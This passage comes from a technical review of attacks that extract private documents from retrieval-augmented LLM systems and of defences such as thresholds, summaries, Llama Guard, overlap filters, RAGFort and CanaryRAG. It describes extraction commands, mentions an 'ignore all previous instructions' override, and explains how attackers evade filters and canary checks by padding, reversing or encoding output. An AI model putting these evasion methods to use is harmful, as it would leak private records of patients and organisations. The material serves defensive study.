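Attackers can regain some of the score they lose to the threshold by making their queries more varied. Forcing each new query to differ from all earlier ones raised DGEA's score under the threshold from 24.0% to 30.4%, and that of random embeddings from 28.7% to 36.8%.

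A threshold that works in one system may do little in another. *LeakDojo* used a minimum retrieval score of 0.75 in all its experiments, including the one in which Pirates leaked 88.3% on the Enron emails. Embedding models differ in how widely they spread their scores, so an operator has to choose the threshold by testing it on real questions.

Re-ranking offers even less protection. A re-ranker is a second model that compares the query with each candidate chunk more carefully and puts the best matches first. This improves answers to real questions, but the order matters little to an attacker who wants the whole collection. In tests by Xie and colleagues, attackers recovered on average 98% as much with re-ranking as without it. *LeakDojo* found no statistically significant effect on leakage either.

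Query rewriting, another common addition, can even help the attacker. A rewriter turns one question into several variants to find more relevant chunks. In *LeakDojo*, rewriting increased the average number of distinct chunks retrieved, with the largest gains for poorly designed attacks.

### Instructions and summaries

The operator can also control what the generator does with the chunks, without changing retrieval. The simplest method is a line in the system prompt that forbids revealing raw or private text. In the benchmark, this reduced both copying and the success rate for most attacks. IKEA was again the exception, because the generator can answer its questions without breaking the instruction.

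The prohibition and the attacker's command reach the generator in the same prompt, so the result depends heavily on wording. Qi, Sahu and colleagues compared four versions of the command. The least successful version told the model to ignore all previous instructions, which often triggers built-in refusals. A longer, multi-step command worked best, ahead of a role-play prompt and a simple request to repeat the context.

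Summarising is a stronger measure. The benchmark's version prompts the generator to summarise the retrieved chunks and include only what the question requires. This reduced copying for every attack. If the query is unrelated to the chunks, the generator has nothing relevant to summarise, and the attacker may get an empty answer.

Its benefit varies widely. The wording score for the random-token attack fell from 100% to 4.2% on a Vietnamese medical collection, but only from 60.7% to 36.1% on a Chinese one. DGEA's score fell from 99.0% to 12.9% on the Vietnamese collection and from 53.4% to 20.8% on the Chinese one.

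Xie and colleagues tested a version that replaces the retrieved passages with summaries. The Pirates attack still recovered 76.0% of a medical collection, down from 97.4%, while RAG-Thief recovered 10.4% of a Wikipedia collection, down from 49.6%. Across six combinations of attack and system, attackers recovered on average 67% as much as they did without a defence.

These attackers started with ten prompts on the collection's subject. Without those prompts, recovery under summarisation was close to zero in some cases. Summarising therefore seems to work partly as a relevance filter, and an attacker who can guess the subject can bypass much of that protection.

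A summary can also contain exact text. *LeakDojo* tests a summariser, a separate model that processes the chunks before the generator sees them. It is instructed to select the passages relevant to the question and copy them exactly where possible. With Gemma 3 27B as the generator and a collection of scientific abstracts, the summariser cut leakage from 20.2% to 0.9%, but it also cut faithfulness, a score for how well the answers agree with the retrieved text, from 86.4 to 41.4. With Kimi K2 and a medical collection, leakage rose from 4.0% to 7.0%.

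Another defense, SAGE, rewrites the entire document collection before anyone asks a question, keeping the meaning but avoiding the original wording. On the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections, it beat the summary and the system prompt, with an average semantic similarity score of 53.1% across the attacks. VAGUE-GATE, which paraphrases only sensitive parts of the retrieved passages, did less well because it leaves most of the surrounding text unchanged.

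Qi, Sahu and colleagues estimate that rewriting the medical collection with SAGE would cost about $217 and rewriting the Enron emails about $6,100, and that each would take more than ten days to process. The cost may be acceptable for a valuable archive, but an attacker can still steal the rewritten version, and the facts in it may be what a competitor wants.

### A general safety model as a guard

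Many operators already use a safety model to screen conversations for harmful content. Coşğun and colleagues tested whether one such model, Llama Guard 3 8B, also stops extraction. It first checked the full prompt, including the retrieved documents and the attacker's command. If it labelled the prompt unsafe, the system returned a fixed refusal. Otherwise the generator wrote an answer, and Llama Guard checked that too. Blocked queries counted towards the attacker's query budget.

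The researchers ran SNAPRAG against the same five systems as before, with the same budgets of 1,000 or 2,000 queries. The last column shows the hazard category the guard assigned most often to what it blocked, and that category's share of the unsafe labels.

| Knowledge base | Queries blocked | Recovered without guard | Recovered with guard | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 16.7% | 69.7% | 58.0% | Specialised advice (80%) |
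| Wikipedia | 40.8% | 68.5% | 50.7% | Hate (50%) |
| Neural Bridge | 10.8% | 79.3% | 75.3% | Privacy (23%) |
| TREC-COVID | 6.7% | 92.1% | 91.8% | Specialised advice (91%) |
| SciDocs | 1.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% | Intellectual property (42%) |

The guard blocked some attacks, but often for reasons unrelated to extraction. Every query included the same demand for exact copies, yet the share blocked was 34 times as high on Wikipedia as on SciDocs, so the difference must come mainly from the rest of the prompt. Medical passages triggered the label for specialised advice, and Wikipedia articles about historical conflicts and protected groups probably triggered the label for hate.

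Llama Guard 3 sorts unsafe content into 14 categories, including violent crime, weapons, self-harm and elections. Only privacy and intellectual property come close to describing extraction, and together they account for 270 of the 1,422 unsafe labels, or 19%. The prednisone chunk is harmless to read, but copying it out is a problem because the collection is private and the user has no right to take it. A model that screens for dangerous content cannot detect that kind of violation.

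The guard may also block legitimate users, because an ordinary question about a historical conflict brings the same Wikipedia passages into the prompt as an attack does. Coşğun and colleagues tested only attacks, so the size of this problem is unknown.

Blocking 40.8% of the queries did not protect the Wikipedia collection, because the attacker could keep sending queries. Most chunks can be retrieved by many different queries, so blocking one usually delays the theft of a chunk without preventing it. RAG-Thief recovered almost as much from this system with the guard (55.9%) as without it (56.2%).

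The results in *LeakDojo* support the idea that the problem is what the guard was trained to find. Llama Guard 3 made almost no difference to plain requests for copies, while the much smaller Prompt Guard 2 stopped most of them. Neither did much against the sorting request.

### Comparing the answer with its sources

An overlap filter compares the answer with the retrieved text and does not examine the query. *RAGLeak* and *LeakDojo* both use a version that flags an answer when its ROUGE-L score with the retrieved text exceeds 0.5.

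Xie and colleagues argue that comparisons like this can't reliably distinguish legitimate use from leakage. An attacker can get past filters that compare wording by disguising the output. Comparing meaning has a more basic problem, because a good answer and a leak both draw on the same chunk. If a patient and an extraction program receive the same answer about prednisone, both copies are equally similar to the chunk, so no threshold or better embedding model can separate them.

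The argument is convincing for paraphrases, but it doesn't apply to plain copying. Ordinary answers rarely repeat several entire chunks word for word, so a filter can flag an answer that does without inferring the user's intent. In *LeakDojo*, adding the overlap filter reduced leakage from the sorting request from 51.7% to 20.5% for Pirates. The query classifier had missed the request, but the filter could still detect the copied text in the answer.

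The two filters together kept leakage at 3% or less against plain requests in almost every combination of attack, generator and collection. The exceptions were DGEA and RAG-Thief on one collection, where leakage was 8% to 10% with some generators.

The formula may explain part of what got past the overlap filter. The filter uses the F1 version of ROUGE-L, which falls as the answer gets longer. If an answer of m words contains a complete 20-word chunk and has nothing else in common with it, the score is

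2 × 20 / (m + 20)

This falls to 0.5 when m reaches 60, so an attacker can hide a full copy by asking for enough extra text around it. An answer that copies five 20-word chunks scores only 0.33 against any one of them. Comparing the answer with all five chunks joined together fixes this, but then an answer that copies just one of the five scores 0.33.

*LeakDojo* counts leaks by recall, the share of the chunk that reappears in the answer, because extra text doesn't lower it. An answer can therefore count as a leak and still pass the filter. A filter based on recall would catch such answers but might raise more false alarms, since a long answer on the same subject will share many words with the chunk anyway.

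Disguised output is harder to detect. If the generator writes the prednisone chunk with its 20 words in reverse order, the longest common subsequence is a single word, and the score drops from 1.00 to 2/40 = 0.05. The attacker can restore the original with one line of code. Translation and simple encodings also defeat word comparison. An attacker can try to evade checks for known disguises by choosing a new one.

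An overlap filter can also make the opposite error and block legitimate quotation. Xie and colleagues reply that exact quotation is typically needed for public texts such as laws, which need no protection. This is less convincing for a company's internal manual. An engineer may need the exact wording of a safety procedure and be entitled to it, but the filter would block the answer.

Lowering the threshold makes false alarms more likely, and switching to similarity of meaning makes them more likely still. In the prednisone example, the paraphrase that kept every detail had an assumed embedding similarity of 0.93. A filter strict enough to block it would also block the best answer to a patient who asked for those details.

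### Checking where a defence acts

A defence can also look effective because the test measures something other than the leak that matters. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Mind the Hook*, examined the source code of five defences to see which part of the system each changed, then compared this with what the usual privacy scores measure. They wrote all five themselves, some as simplified versions of published methods. Their results therefore don't show whether the published methods work, but they do show how a defence can score better on a benchmark than it deserves.

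Three of the programs added random noise to the retrieval scores, an approach inspired by differential privacy, which limits what an output can reveal about any single record. Each also had a function meant to protect the generated text, but it was a placeholder that returned the text unchanged.

With these defences, the attacker's score on a membership inference test, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell from 70.5 to between 41.5 and 59.3. But in all three cases the answers contained slightly more names and email addresses, at most 7% above the undefended average of 3.93 per run. Someone who saw only the membership scores could have concluded that the system protected its documents.

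A fourth program masked text that looked like an email address. On a collection of synthetic emails, it reduced the average number of leaked addresses per run from 5.30 to zero, but leaked personal names rose from 4.00 to 6.15. The masking didn't protect names, though Li and colleagues don't claim that it caused the increase.

The fifth program replaced names and addresses with stock substitutes in both the retrieved text and the answer. To test it, the researchers planted a unique, invented email address in each of 50 documents and searched the answers for exact matches. Over three runs, an attacker recovered 53 of 150 addresses without a defence and none with the substitution.

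The test can't show whether the same program also eliminated leaks of personal names, as it appeared to, because the scoring software ignored every name on the program's list of substitutes. Names the program inserted could therefore never count as leaks. Planted addresses avoid this problem because the researchers know which strings to look for.

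## RAGFort: separating topics in the index and restricting the generator

A similarity threshold limits which chunks a query can reach, and a summary limits how much of each chunk gets into the answer. In *RAGFort*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) pursue both aims with a single defence, because an attacker can work through a collection in two ways. The attacker can stay within a topic and collect every record about, say, rashes and steroids, which they call intra-class extraction, or move across the collection from rashes to allergies to asthma and so on, which they call inter-class extraction.

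The RAGFort and CanaryRAG papers both have "dual-path" in their titles, but the term means different things. RAGFort's two paths are these routes of leakage, which it is designed to close. CanaryRAG's are two generations that run side by side, and it checks the output of each. RAGFort produces one answer per query and never raises an alarm.

Li, Pan and colleagues also argue that a threshold and a summary work poorly together, because a summary hides individual records best when it blends many chunks and a strict threshold leaves only a few. An operator can still use both, but the summary then protects less.

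### Simulating a stolen collection

To test whether blocking one extraction route would be enough, the researchers removed part of a collection, as if a defence had protected it perfectly, and built a rival question-answering system from the rest. They removed individual entries within each topic in one version, entire topics in another, and both in a third. They varied the protected share from 0 to 60% and measured how many questions the rival system answered correctly.

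Its accuracy fell much faster when both kinds of material were missing, but that may just be because the third version lost more text. If each kind of removal takes out 30% of the entries independently, the two together take out 51%, and the paper doesn't specify how the removals were counted. The experiment also doesn't show which route matters more, because the paper's labels contradict its descriptions. The version labelled "inter-class protection" is the one that lost entries within topics.

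### Moving the topics apart

RAGFort builds a new index to protect against movement between topics. It first uses the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN to group chunks whose existing vectors lie close together. HDBSCAN infers the number of groups from the data, and each group becomes a topic, so nobody has to label the documents by hand.

The operator then trains a new embedding model, or encoder, on these groups. Two chunks from the same group form a pair that training should pull together, and two chunks from different groups form a pair that it should push apart. The loss function comes from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), where it gives closely aligned vectors to all items with the same label. For one chunk i in a training batch, the loss is

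loss(i) = −(1/|P|) Σ log [ exp(sim(i, p)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(i, a)/τ) ]

P is the set of other chunks in the batch with the same topic as i. The outer sum runs over each p in P, and the inner sum runs over every chunk a in the batch except i. "Sim" is cosine similarity, and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

Suppose the batch contains the prednisone chunk, another record about a rash, and a record about asthma. If the other rash record has a similarity of 0.6 to the prednisone chunk, the asthma record has a similarity of 0.5, and τ is 0.1, the loss is 0.31. If training moves the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.0003.

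After training, the operator computes a new vector for every chunk and replaces the old index. The text of the chunks and the encoder that turns users' questions into vectors stay the same. The retriever therefore compares vectors from two different encoders, which is meaningful only if both still place similar texts in similar directions. Li, Pan and colleagues don't explain how they ensure this.

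The new index can hinder attacks like RAG-Thief, whose queries are invented continuations of stolen chunks. In an ordinary index, a continuation of the prednisone chunk might fetch four records about rashes and one about asthma in a patient who took the same drug. The asthma record would let the attacker start extracting records on a new topic. With the topics further apart, all five nearest chunks are more likely to concern rashes, and the attacker keeps getting the same ones.

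An attacker who can start in many topics needs such links less. *ALDEN* takes its first topics from public datasets if the attacker knows nothing about the target. It then groups keywords from the stolen text into topics, estimates how common each topic is, and gradually lowers the weight of those it has queried often. SNAPRAG, by Coşğun and colleagues, aims far from the text it has already stolen. Both attacks appeared after RAGFort, and its own tests include neither.

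Separation could also hurt honest users. A patient who asks whether prednisone for a rash will affect their diabetes needs records from two topics, and the new index makes it harder for one query to fetch both. Pulling chunks together within a topic could also make the best match harder to pick out.

### Two models write one answer

To limit copying within a topic, RAGFort changes how the system writes its answer. A draft model, usually a smaller one, proposes tokens, and a second model, the verifier, checks them. In the extended version from 2025, Li, Pan and colleagues list the pairs they used: Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Gemma models with 4 and 27 billion, and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion that filled both roles at different temperatures. (Temperature here means how much randomness goes into the choice of each token.)

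The arrangement comes from speculative decoding, a technique for faster generation. The draft model proposes a block of tokens, and the verifier computes probabilities for all of them at once. The system accepts a proposed token y with probability min(1, p(y)/q(y)), where q(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the draft model and the verifier give to y. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the block and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the verifier gives more probability than the draft model does. The resulting text has the same distribution as text from the verifier alone.

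Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, added a choice at each position. The system can keep the draft model's token as it is, or it can apply the verifier's test. RAGFort uses their rule with one extra term. The verifier takes over if

max q(y) < max p(y) − α D(p, q) + η q(z)/p(z)

D(p, q) measures how much the models disagree by adding up p(y) − q(y) over all tokens y for which p is higher. The last term is the extra one. In it, z is a retrieved chunk, and q(z) and p(z) are the two models' probabilities of generating that chunk. This term grows when the draft model is more likely than the verifier to reproduce the chunk, which makes the verifier more likely to take over. α and η are adjustable weights.

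Suppose an answer has reached the words "prednisone daily for". The draft model gives a probability of 0.8 to "two", the next word in the chunk, and 0.1 to "several". The verifier gives them 0.2 and 0.7, and both models give every other word the same probability, so D is 0.6. With α = 0.5 and no extra term, the right-hand side is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This is less than 0.8, so the draft model's choice is kept. If the draft model is three times as likely as the verifier to reproduce the chunk and η is 0.2, the extra term adds 0.6. The right-hand side is now 1.0, and the verifier takes over. It accepts "two" with probability 0.2/0.8, or 25%, and otherwise replaces it with "several".

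RAGFort treats all retrieved text as sensitive, rather than withholding particular words or facts. It shifts output probabilities toward those of the model that is less likely to copy the retrieved text.

Switching models can help only where their predictions differ. When a command to copy succeeds, both models often predict the chunk's next word with near certainty, so switching changes nothing. A bigger verifier may not copy less, either. In tests by Qi, Zhang and colleagues, the largest Llama 2 model copied more than the smallest.

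Li, Pan and colleagues prove that if both models' probabilities are close to the true distribution of the text, their rule comes close to minimizing a loss that combines prediction errors, disagreement between the models and the chunk term. The proof does not establish a limit on the number of chunks an attacker can recover.

### How much leakage it prevented

The researchers tested RAGFort on 2,500 medical questions and answers, 2,000 Enron emails and 320 maths problems, with five chunks per query. They used two attacks, RAG-Thief and one from Cohen and colleagues that they call Worm-Attack. Worm-Attack ran for 1,000 rounds.

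RAG-Thief started with 300 prompts for the medical collection, 250 for the emails and 50 for the maths problems, all written by a GPT model. Each prompt retrieved five chunks, so these prompts alone could have retrieved at least 60% of every collection. The attacker probably had access to many topics from the beginning, which makes this a demanding test of topic separation.

The table shows chunk recovery rates. Each figure is an average over the three generators, calculated from the published results.

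| Collection and attack | No defence | Re-ranking | Summaries | New index only | Two models only | Full RAGFort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Worm-Attack | 16.6% | 15.7% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Medical, RAG-Thief | 56.2% | 54.4% | 45.7% | 42.3% | 48.4% | 28.0% |
| Enron, Worm-Attack | 30.9% | 27.0% | 25.9% | 22.9% | 25.3% | 13.0% |
| Enron, RAG-Thief | 51.5% | 44.9% | 44.9% | 33.2% | 36.5% | 20.9% |
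| Maths, Worm-Attack | 46.6% | 40.9% | 40.2% | 36.7% | 43.3% | 29.1% |
| Maths, RAG-Thief | 69.1% | 65.6% | 62.9% | 53.6% | 60.5% | 38.1% |

With the full defence, attackers recovered on average 51% as much as they did with no defence, compared with 91% under re-ranking and 87% under summaries. These averages imply that RAGFort cuts recovery by 44% relative to re-ranking and 41% relative to summaries, less than the cut of more than half claimed in the paper's introduction. RAG-Thief still recovered about 700 of the 2,500 medical chunks.

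The new index alone reduced recovery to 75% of the undefended level, and the two models alone reduced it to 83%. The index was more effective than the models in 14 of the 18 combinations of collection, generator and attack. If the index and the models worked independently, combining them would reduce recovery to 62% of the undefended level (0.75 × 0.83). The measured figure was lower, at 51%, which supports the researchers' view that they complement each other.

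It is less clear why the pair of models helps. Against RAG-Thief, the largest relative reductions on all three collections came from the DeepSeek system, where recovery fell from 47.9% to 27.9% for emails. That system used the same model to draft and verify, so a larger, more careful verifier can't explain the result. Some of the protection may come from the difference in temperature, since more random choices make exact copying less reliable. The experiments don't include a comparison with a single model at a higher temperature, which would test this.

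### Accuracy and computing cost

To measure the effect on ordinary users, Li, Pan and colleagues asked questions based on each collection and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of collection and generator, and rose by 0.1 points in the ninth. The largest drop was from 85.3% to 82.8%, with Qwen on maths problems, although the researchers write in the paper's text that every loss was below two points. They attribute the losses mainly to the weaker draft models and recommend stronger ones where accuracy matters. The questions don't specifically test whether users can still get answers that draw on several topics.

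The reported reductions in computation are harder to accept. The number of arithmetic operations fell by 46% to 59% with Qwen and by 60% to 70% with Gemma, and barely changed with DeepSeek. The researchers attribute the reductions to the smaller model doing work that the larger one used to do. Yet the verifier has to compute probabilities for every proposed token, including those it doesn't replace.

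*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) gives a formula for the total number of operations in speculative decoding, which can exceed that of ordinary generation. With blocks of five tokens, a draft model half the size of the verifier and no rejections, the total is 42% higher than for the verifier alone, and any rejection raises it further. The reported savings may therefore leave out some of the verifier's work. In a later comparison, Xie and colleagues put RAGFort's total at 3.25 times that of an undefended system.

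### What the operator has to provide

RAGFort requires the operator to train an encoder for each system and recompute the vectors of the whole collection. Xie and colleagues point out that this work grows in proportion to the size of the knowledge base. New documents need vectors from the new encoder, and a new subject may require repeating the clustering and training, which makes RAG less convenient.

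The operator must also run two models during generation, or one model in two roles. Xie and colleagues warn that this can nearly double the response time and introduce errors into the text. The rule compares probabilities token by token, so both models need the same vocabulary and the operator needs access to their probabilities. An operator whose generator is a rented service that returns only finished text can't use this half of the defence.

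RAGFort also requires choosing values for α, η and the temperatures. In the extended version, Li, Pan and colleagues leave to further studies how sensitive RAGFort is to these settings and how efficient it is in practical use.

### Slower theft without an alarm

RAGFort reduces how much an attacker gains from each query, but it doesn't classify queries as attacks or harmless, so it has no true or false positive rate. It never blocks an honest user by mistake, but an attacker can continue until the query budget runs out. Xie and colleagues criticise earlier defences in general for making extraction harder without identifying who is responsible. RAGFort had the lowest average recovery rate of the earlier defences in their tests, but attackers still recovered 60% as much as they did without any defence.

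A simple calculation shows how persistence can offset the protection. Suppose a query aimed at a certain chunk recovers it with probability h, and repeated attempts are independent. After m attempts, the probability of success is

1 − (1 − h)^m

If the defence cuts h from 50% to 25%, a single attempt succeeds half as often. But if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 58%, which is higher than the chance for a single attempt against the undefended system. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and some chunks may become very hard to retrieve. The published recovery rates come from attacks of fixed length, so they don't show whether recovery would level off or keep rising with more queries.

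The extra queries give the operator more chances to notice unusual traffic, but RAGFort does not identify which users to investigate. The operator needs a separate detector to suspend an account after a few suspicious queries.

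## Canary tokens in the retrieved text and the check on the output stream

CanaryRAG is a detector that stops any answer containing one of its canary tokens. Xie and colleagues published it in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They took the idea from a 1998 defence for C programs.

### The stack canary

When a program calls a function, it reserves memory for the function's variables in an area called the stack. Nearby it stores the return address, the place in the code where the program should continue once the function finishes. Many C programs copy input into a fixed-size array without checking that it fits, so an attacker can send enough input to write past the end of the array and overwrite the return address. The function then returns to code that the attacker supplied, which runs with the program's rights, including any administrator rights.

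*StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) presented a compiler change of under 100 lines that detects overwritten return addresses. Each compiled function starts by putting a random value, the canary word, next to its return address. Before returning, the function checks that the value is still there and halts the program if it isn't. The canary word is named after the canaries that Welsh miners took underground.

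The check works because the attacker can only write memory in sequence, so a write that starts in the array has to overwrite the canary before it reaches the return address. The program's own statements never change the canary, so a changed value means something has overflowed. The program detects the overflow before jumping to the attacker's code, but the canary doesn't prevent the overflow.

Cowan and colleagues saw two ways around the check. An attacker could skip over the canary, but this requires an unusual gap in the copied data, and the researchers expected it to be rare. An attacker could also guess the canary's value and write it back, so Cowan and colleagues had each program choose new random values when it starts. They then ran existing exploits against eight vulnerable programs, and the canary stopped the attacks on all eight. An adjusted attack still succeeded against two of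 the programs because it overwrote something other than a return address.

### From confidentiality to integrity

Xie and colleagues think that the operator of a RAG system cannot reliably tell from a single exchange whether an answer breaches confidentiality by revealing too much. An extraction attack consists of many exchanges, and by the time the pattern is clear, the attacker may have much of the collection.

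They therefore check integrity instead, meaning whether the generator used the retrieved text as intended or copied it out. The operator wants the generator to write an answer from the retrieved chunks. Copying them out breaks that rule whatever the user's motive, so the detector doesn't have to infer intent. Software can check the rule if the chunks contain something that appears in the output when the generator copies them but not when it uses them normally.

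Xie and colleagues describe integrity as a practical proxy for confidentiality, but one can be violated without the other. The check may flag a user who is entitled to an exact quotation, and it misses an attacker who collects facts from paraphrased answers.

Unlike StackGuard's canary, which reveals an attack when its value changes, a canary in retrieved text reveals one when it appears in the answer. This makes secrecy less important. An attacker who knows a stack canary can write the correct value back and pass the check. An attacker who knows a text canary can do little with it except tell the generator to leave it out, and a rough description of the string would be enough for that. Xie and colleagues don't require their canaries to be secret, and they allow for attackers who know them.

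The analogy with stack canaries is weakest on guarantees. A program leaves its stack canary alone because the compiler produced no instruction that would touch it, apart from the check. A generator reads the text canary along with the rest of the prompt, and nothing in its design prevents it from repeating the string in response to a normal query or omitting it when it copies the retrieved text. Xie and colleagues rely on the observation that models almost never produced the random strings under normal queries and usually did under extraction, a tendency that could differ between models.

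Skipping the canary is also much easier in CanaryRAG than in StackGuard, where it takes a rare kind of bug. A language model may leave the canaries out if the attacker asks for the text without any odd codes. CanaryRAG therefore also runs the oracle path, a parallel test generation that should reproduce the canaries, and raises an alarm if too few appear in it.

### Inserting the strings

The retriever fetches chunks c₁, …, cₙ exactly as it would without the defence. The operator's software then takes canaries from a set τ = {κ₁, …, κₘ} and inserts them into each chunk with a function Φ:

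c̃ᵢ = Φ(cᵢ, τ)

Finally it assembles the prompt as usual, with the marked chunks in place of the originals. Xie and colleagues call the generation from this prompt the target path. It is the one that answers the user, and no canary should appear in it. With the invented canary vq7Kx29Tm4, the prednisone chunk from the health-advice service might enter the prompt like this:

> vq7Kx29Tm4 My doctor gave me 40 mg of prednisone daily for two weeks after the itchy rash spread to both arms.

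CanaryRAG inserts the canaries after retrieval because, if they were stored with the documents, the embedding model would include them in the chunks' vectors, which could change the ranking. Inserting them later leaves the stored text, the index and the retriever unchanged, and new documents need no special treatment. The generator needs no retraining. CanaryRAG does need access to the step that assembles the prompt, and it must be able to read the output and stop it. The operator can change the canaries at any time, even for every query.

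The strings are random and have high entropy, which means that each is one of a very large number of equally likely possibilities. If the software draws n characters at random from an alphabet of a characters, the entropy in bits is

n log₂ a

A ten-character canary drawn from the 62 letters and digits has about 60 bits of entropy, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ possible strings. Xie and colleagues don't prescribe a length, but a canary shouldn't be so short that it already means something. "B12", for example, would appear in legitimate answers about vitamins. Xie and colleagues avoid strings that form words, because the generator might treat a word as relevant to the question.

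*ContextLeak* (2025), a study of how private examples leak from a model's prompt, uses three kinds of canary: random hexadecimal characters, words that are rare in the dataset, and false statements such as "the sun rises in the west". A false statement could survive paraphrase or translation, so it might reveal leaks that a random string would miss. But in a live service the generator could present it to a patient as fact, and a simple text search would not find it if the wording changed. A rare word might belong in a correct answer. These drawbacks matter much less in an audit, where no real user reads the output.

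### Between the chunks or inside them

An attacker may be able to copy some text before reaching a canary, and where the canary is placed determines how much. Xie and colleagues compared the true positive rates of three placements on their medical test system. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and changes their queries to avoid it.

| Placement of the canaries | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack |
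|---|---|---|
| Between chunks | 97.4% | 88.4% |
| At the end of each sentence | 98.1% | 93.0% |
| At the beginning of each sentence | 98.2% | 94.1% |

Canaries between chunks leave every passage intact, so they are the least likely to disturb the generator, but an attacker can avoid them by copying only part of a single chunk. Placement made little difference against non-adaptive attacks, which tend to request all the retrieved text. Against adaptive attacks, moving the canaries from chunk boundaries to the beginnings of sentences cut the share of missed attacks from 11.6% to 5.9%.

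The non-adaptive and adaptive columns may not describe quite the same system. In the main tests of CanaryRAG, 98.2% is the rate for non-adaptive attacks without the oracle path, and 94.1% is a rate for adaptive attacks with it. Comparing rates across a row may therefore be unsound, though comparisons within a column are probably fine.

Xie and colleagues found no significant difference between the two placements inside chunks. They chose the beginning of the sentence because a canary at the end appears only after the generator has copied the sentence. The detection rates don't reflect this advantage, because an attack counts as detected whether the alarm comes before or after the text has gone out.

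Placing a canary in every sentence of five ten-sentence chunks takes 50 insertions, compared with four if the canaries go only between the chunks. The operator can reuse the same string, but the generator still has to process every copy.

### Checking the answer while the generator writes it

Chat services usually stream their answers, so the user sees the first words before the rest is generated. If the software checked only the finished answer, a copied chunk would already be on the attacker's screen. CanaryRAG therefore collects the tokens in buffers and releases each buffer only after checking it together with the next one. It doesn't check each token alone because a random string usually takes up several tokens.

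Let tok(κ) be the sequence of tokens into which the tokenizer splits the canary κ. The buffer length L has to be at least the length of the longest such sequence:

L ≥ max |tok(κ)|, over all κ in τ

The software cuts the stream into consecutive buffers B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ of at most L tokens. It then joins neighbouring buffers into windows:

Wᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ‖ Bᵢ, for i ≥ 2

Each window gets a value E:

E(Wᵢ) = 1 if Wᵢ contains tok(κ) as an unbroken sequence for some κ in τ, and 0 otherwise

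If E(Wᵢ) = 0, the software sends Bᵢ₋₁ to the user. If E(Wᵢ) = 1, it records an integrity violation, stops the generator and sends nothing more. One violation anywhere is enough to flag the query.

Suppose L = 6 and the tokenizer splits vq7Kx29Tm4 into the five tokens vq, 7K, x2, 9T and m4. For simplicity, each ordinary word and each colon counts as one token. An attacker asks for a copy of the context, and the generator begins, "Here is the first record you asked for: vq7Kx29Tm4 My doctor gave me".

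| Buffer | Tokens | Check when the buffer is full | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | Here, is, the, first, record, you | No window yet | The software holds B₁ |
| B₂ | asked, for, :, vq, 7K, x2 | W₂ contains three of the canary's five tokens | The user receives B₁ |
| B₃ | 9T, m4, My, doctor, gave, me | W₃ contains the whole canary | The software stops the generator and discards B₂ and B₃ |

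The attacker receives "Here is the first record you" and none of the patient's record. If the software had checked each buffer separately, it would have found three canary tokens in B₂ and two in B₃, and would have let both through.

Windows of two buffers are always enough to catch a whole canary if the buffers are full. A canary that starts on the last token of one buffer has at most L − 1 tokens left, and these fit into the next. But the definition by Xie and colleagues allows buffers shorter than L. If the software sent text in two-token buffers, the five-token canary would stretch across at least three of them, and no window would contain all of it. Every buffer except the last should therefore contain L tokens.

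With the same settings, a canary at the end of a sentence can arrive too late to stop most of the text from leaking. Suppose the generator starts with the prednisone chunk, and the canary follows the chunk's last word. The canary's fifth token doesn't arrive until the fifth buffer. By then the software has sent out the first three buffers, which contain 18 of the chunk's 20 words. If the canary is at the beginning instead, the first window contains it, and the attacker receives nothing.

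Longer buffers would reduce this loss, because more text would still be unsent when the alarm came. They would also delay every answer to an honest user, who sees nothing until the generator has filled two buffers (12 tokens when L = 6, 100 when L = 50).

### Very short answers and differently split strings

The formulas do not cover answers that fit into a single buffer. The first window is W₂, so an answer of L tokens or fewer never forms a window, and the check returns no violation whatever the answer contains. Under a literal reading of the release rule, the software would never send such an answer. If a programmer fixed this by sending any leftover text at the end, any canary in it would go out unchecked.

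L determines how much could leak this way. If the buffer is just long enough for the canary, hardly anything else fits. With L = 50, the canary and the entire prednisone chunk would fit into one buffer, and an attacker could ask for one short chunk at a time. The end of a longer answer has a milder version of the same problem, because the last window covers the last buffer but no later window exists to release it.

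The software can solve both problems by starting with an empty buffer B₀, so that the first window W₁ is just B₁, and by sending the last buffer once the last window is clean.

Matching tokens also differs from matching text. The sequence tok(κ) is what the tokenizer produces for the canary on its own. In running text, the same characters may split differently depending on whether a space, a bracket or a letter comes before them. The generator might also write the canary as the tokens vq7, Kx, 29 and Tm4. The user would see the same ten characters, but the token sequence would not match tok(κ), so the formula would return 0.

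It is safer to convert each window back into text and search that for the string. The buffers then have to be long enough for the split that produces the most tokens. This canary's ten letters and digits can't make more than ten tokens, so L = 10 is enough. A text search also suits an operator who rents a generator that streams text without revealing its tokens.

A text search can also ignore capitalization and extra spaces, which would catch a canary written as "v q 7 k x". But each of these adjustments handles only one kind of change. If the generator reverses or encodes the canary, the check on the target path would still miss it, and CanaryRAG relies on the oracle path to detect that.

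### Watermarked documents for tracing a stolen collection

CanaryRAG checks the text before the attacker receives it, so it can use obviously foreign strings. A thief who already has a copy of a dataset can delete such strings. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, therefore hide their markers, which are meant to let a dataset's owner prove that somebody else's RAG system contains the dataset.

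In this method, each canary is an entire document. A language model identifies the topic, subtopic, style and length of a real document, invents new names and things that fit them, and writes an article about what it invented. It also writes a question about the invented content. As it writes the article, the model adds a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words that readers don't notice but a detection program can measure. The owner adds a few of these articles to the dataset and leaves the original documents unchanged.

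Later, the owner asks a suspect system the prepared questions. If the system contains the dataset, its retriever should fetch the invented articles, and some of the watermark carries over into the answers. The owner joins the answers and tests whether the preference is too strong to be chance.

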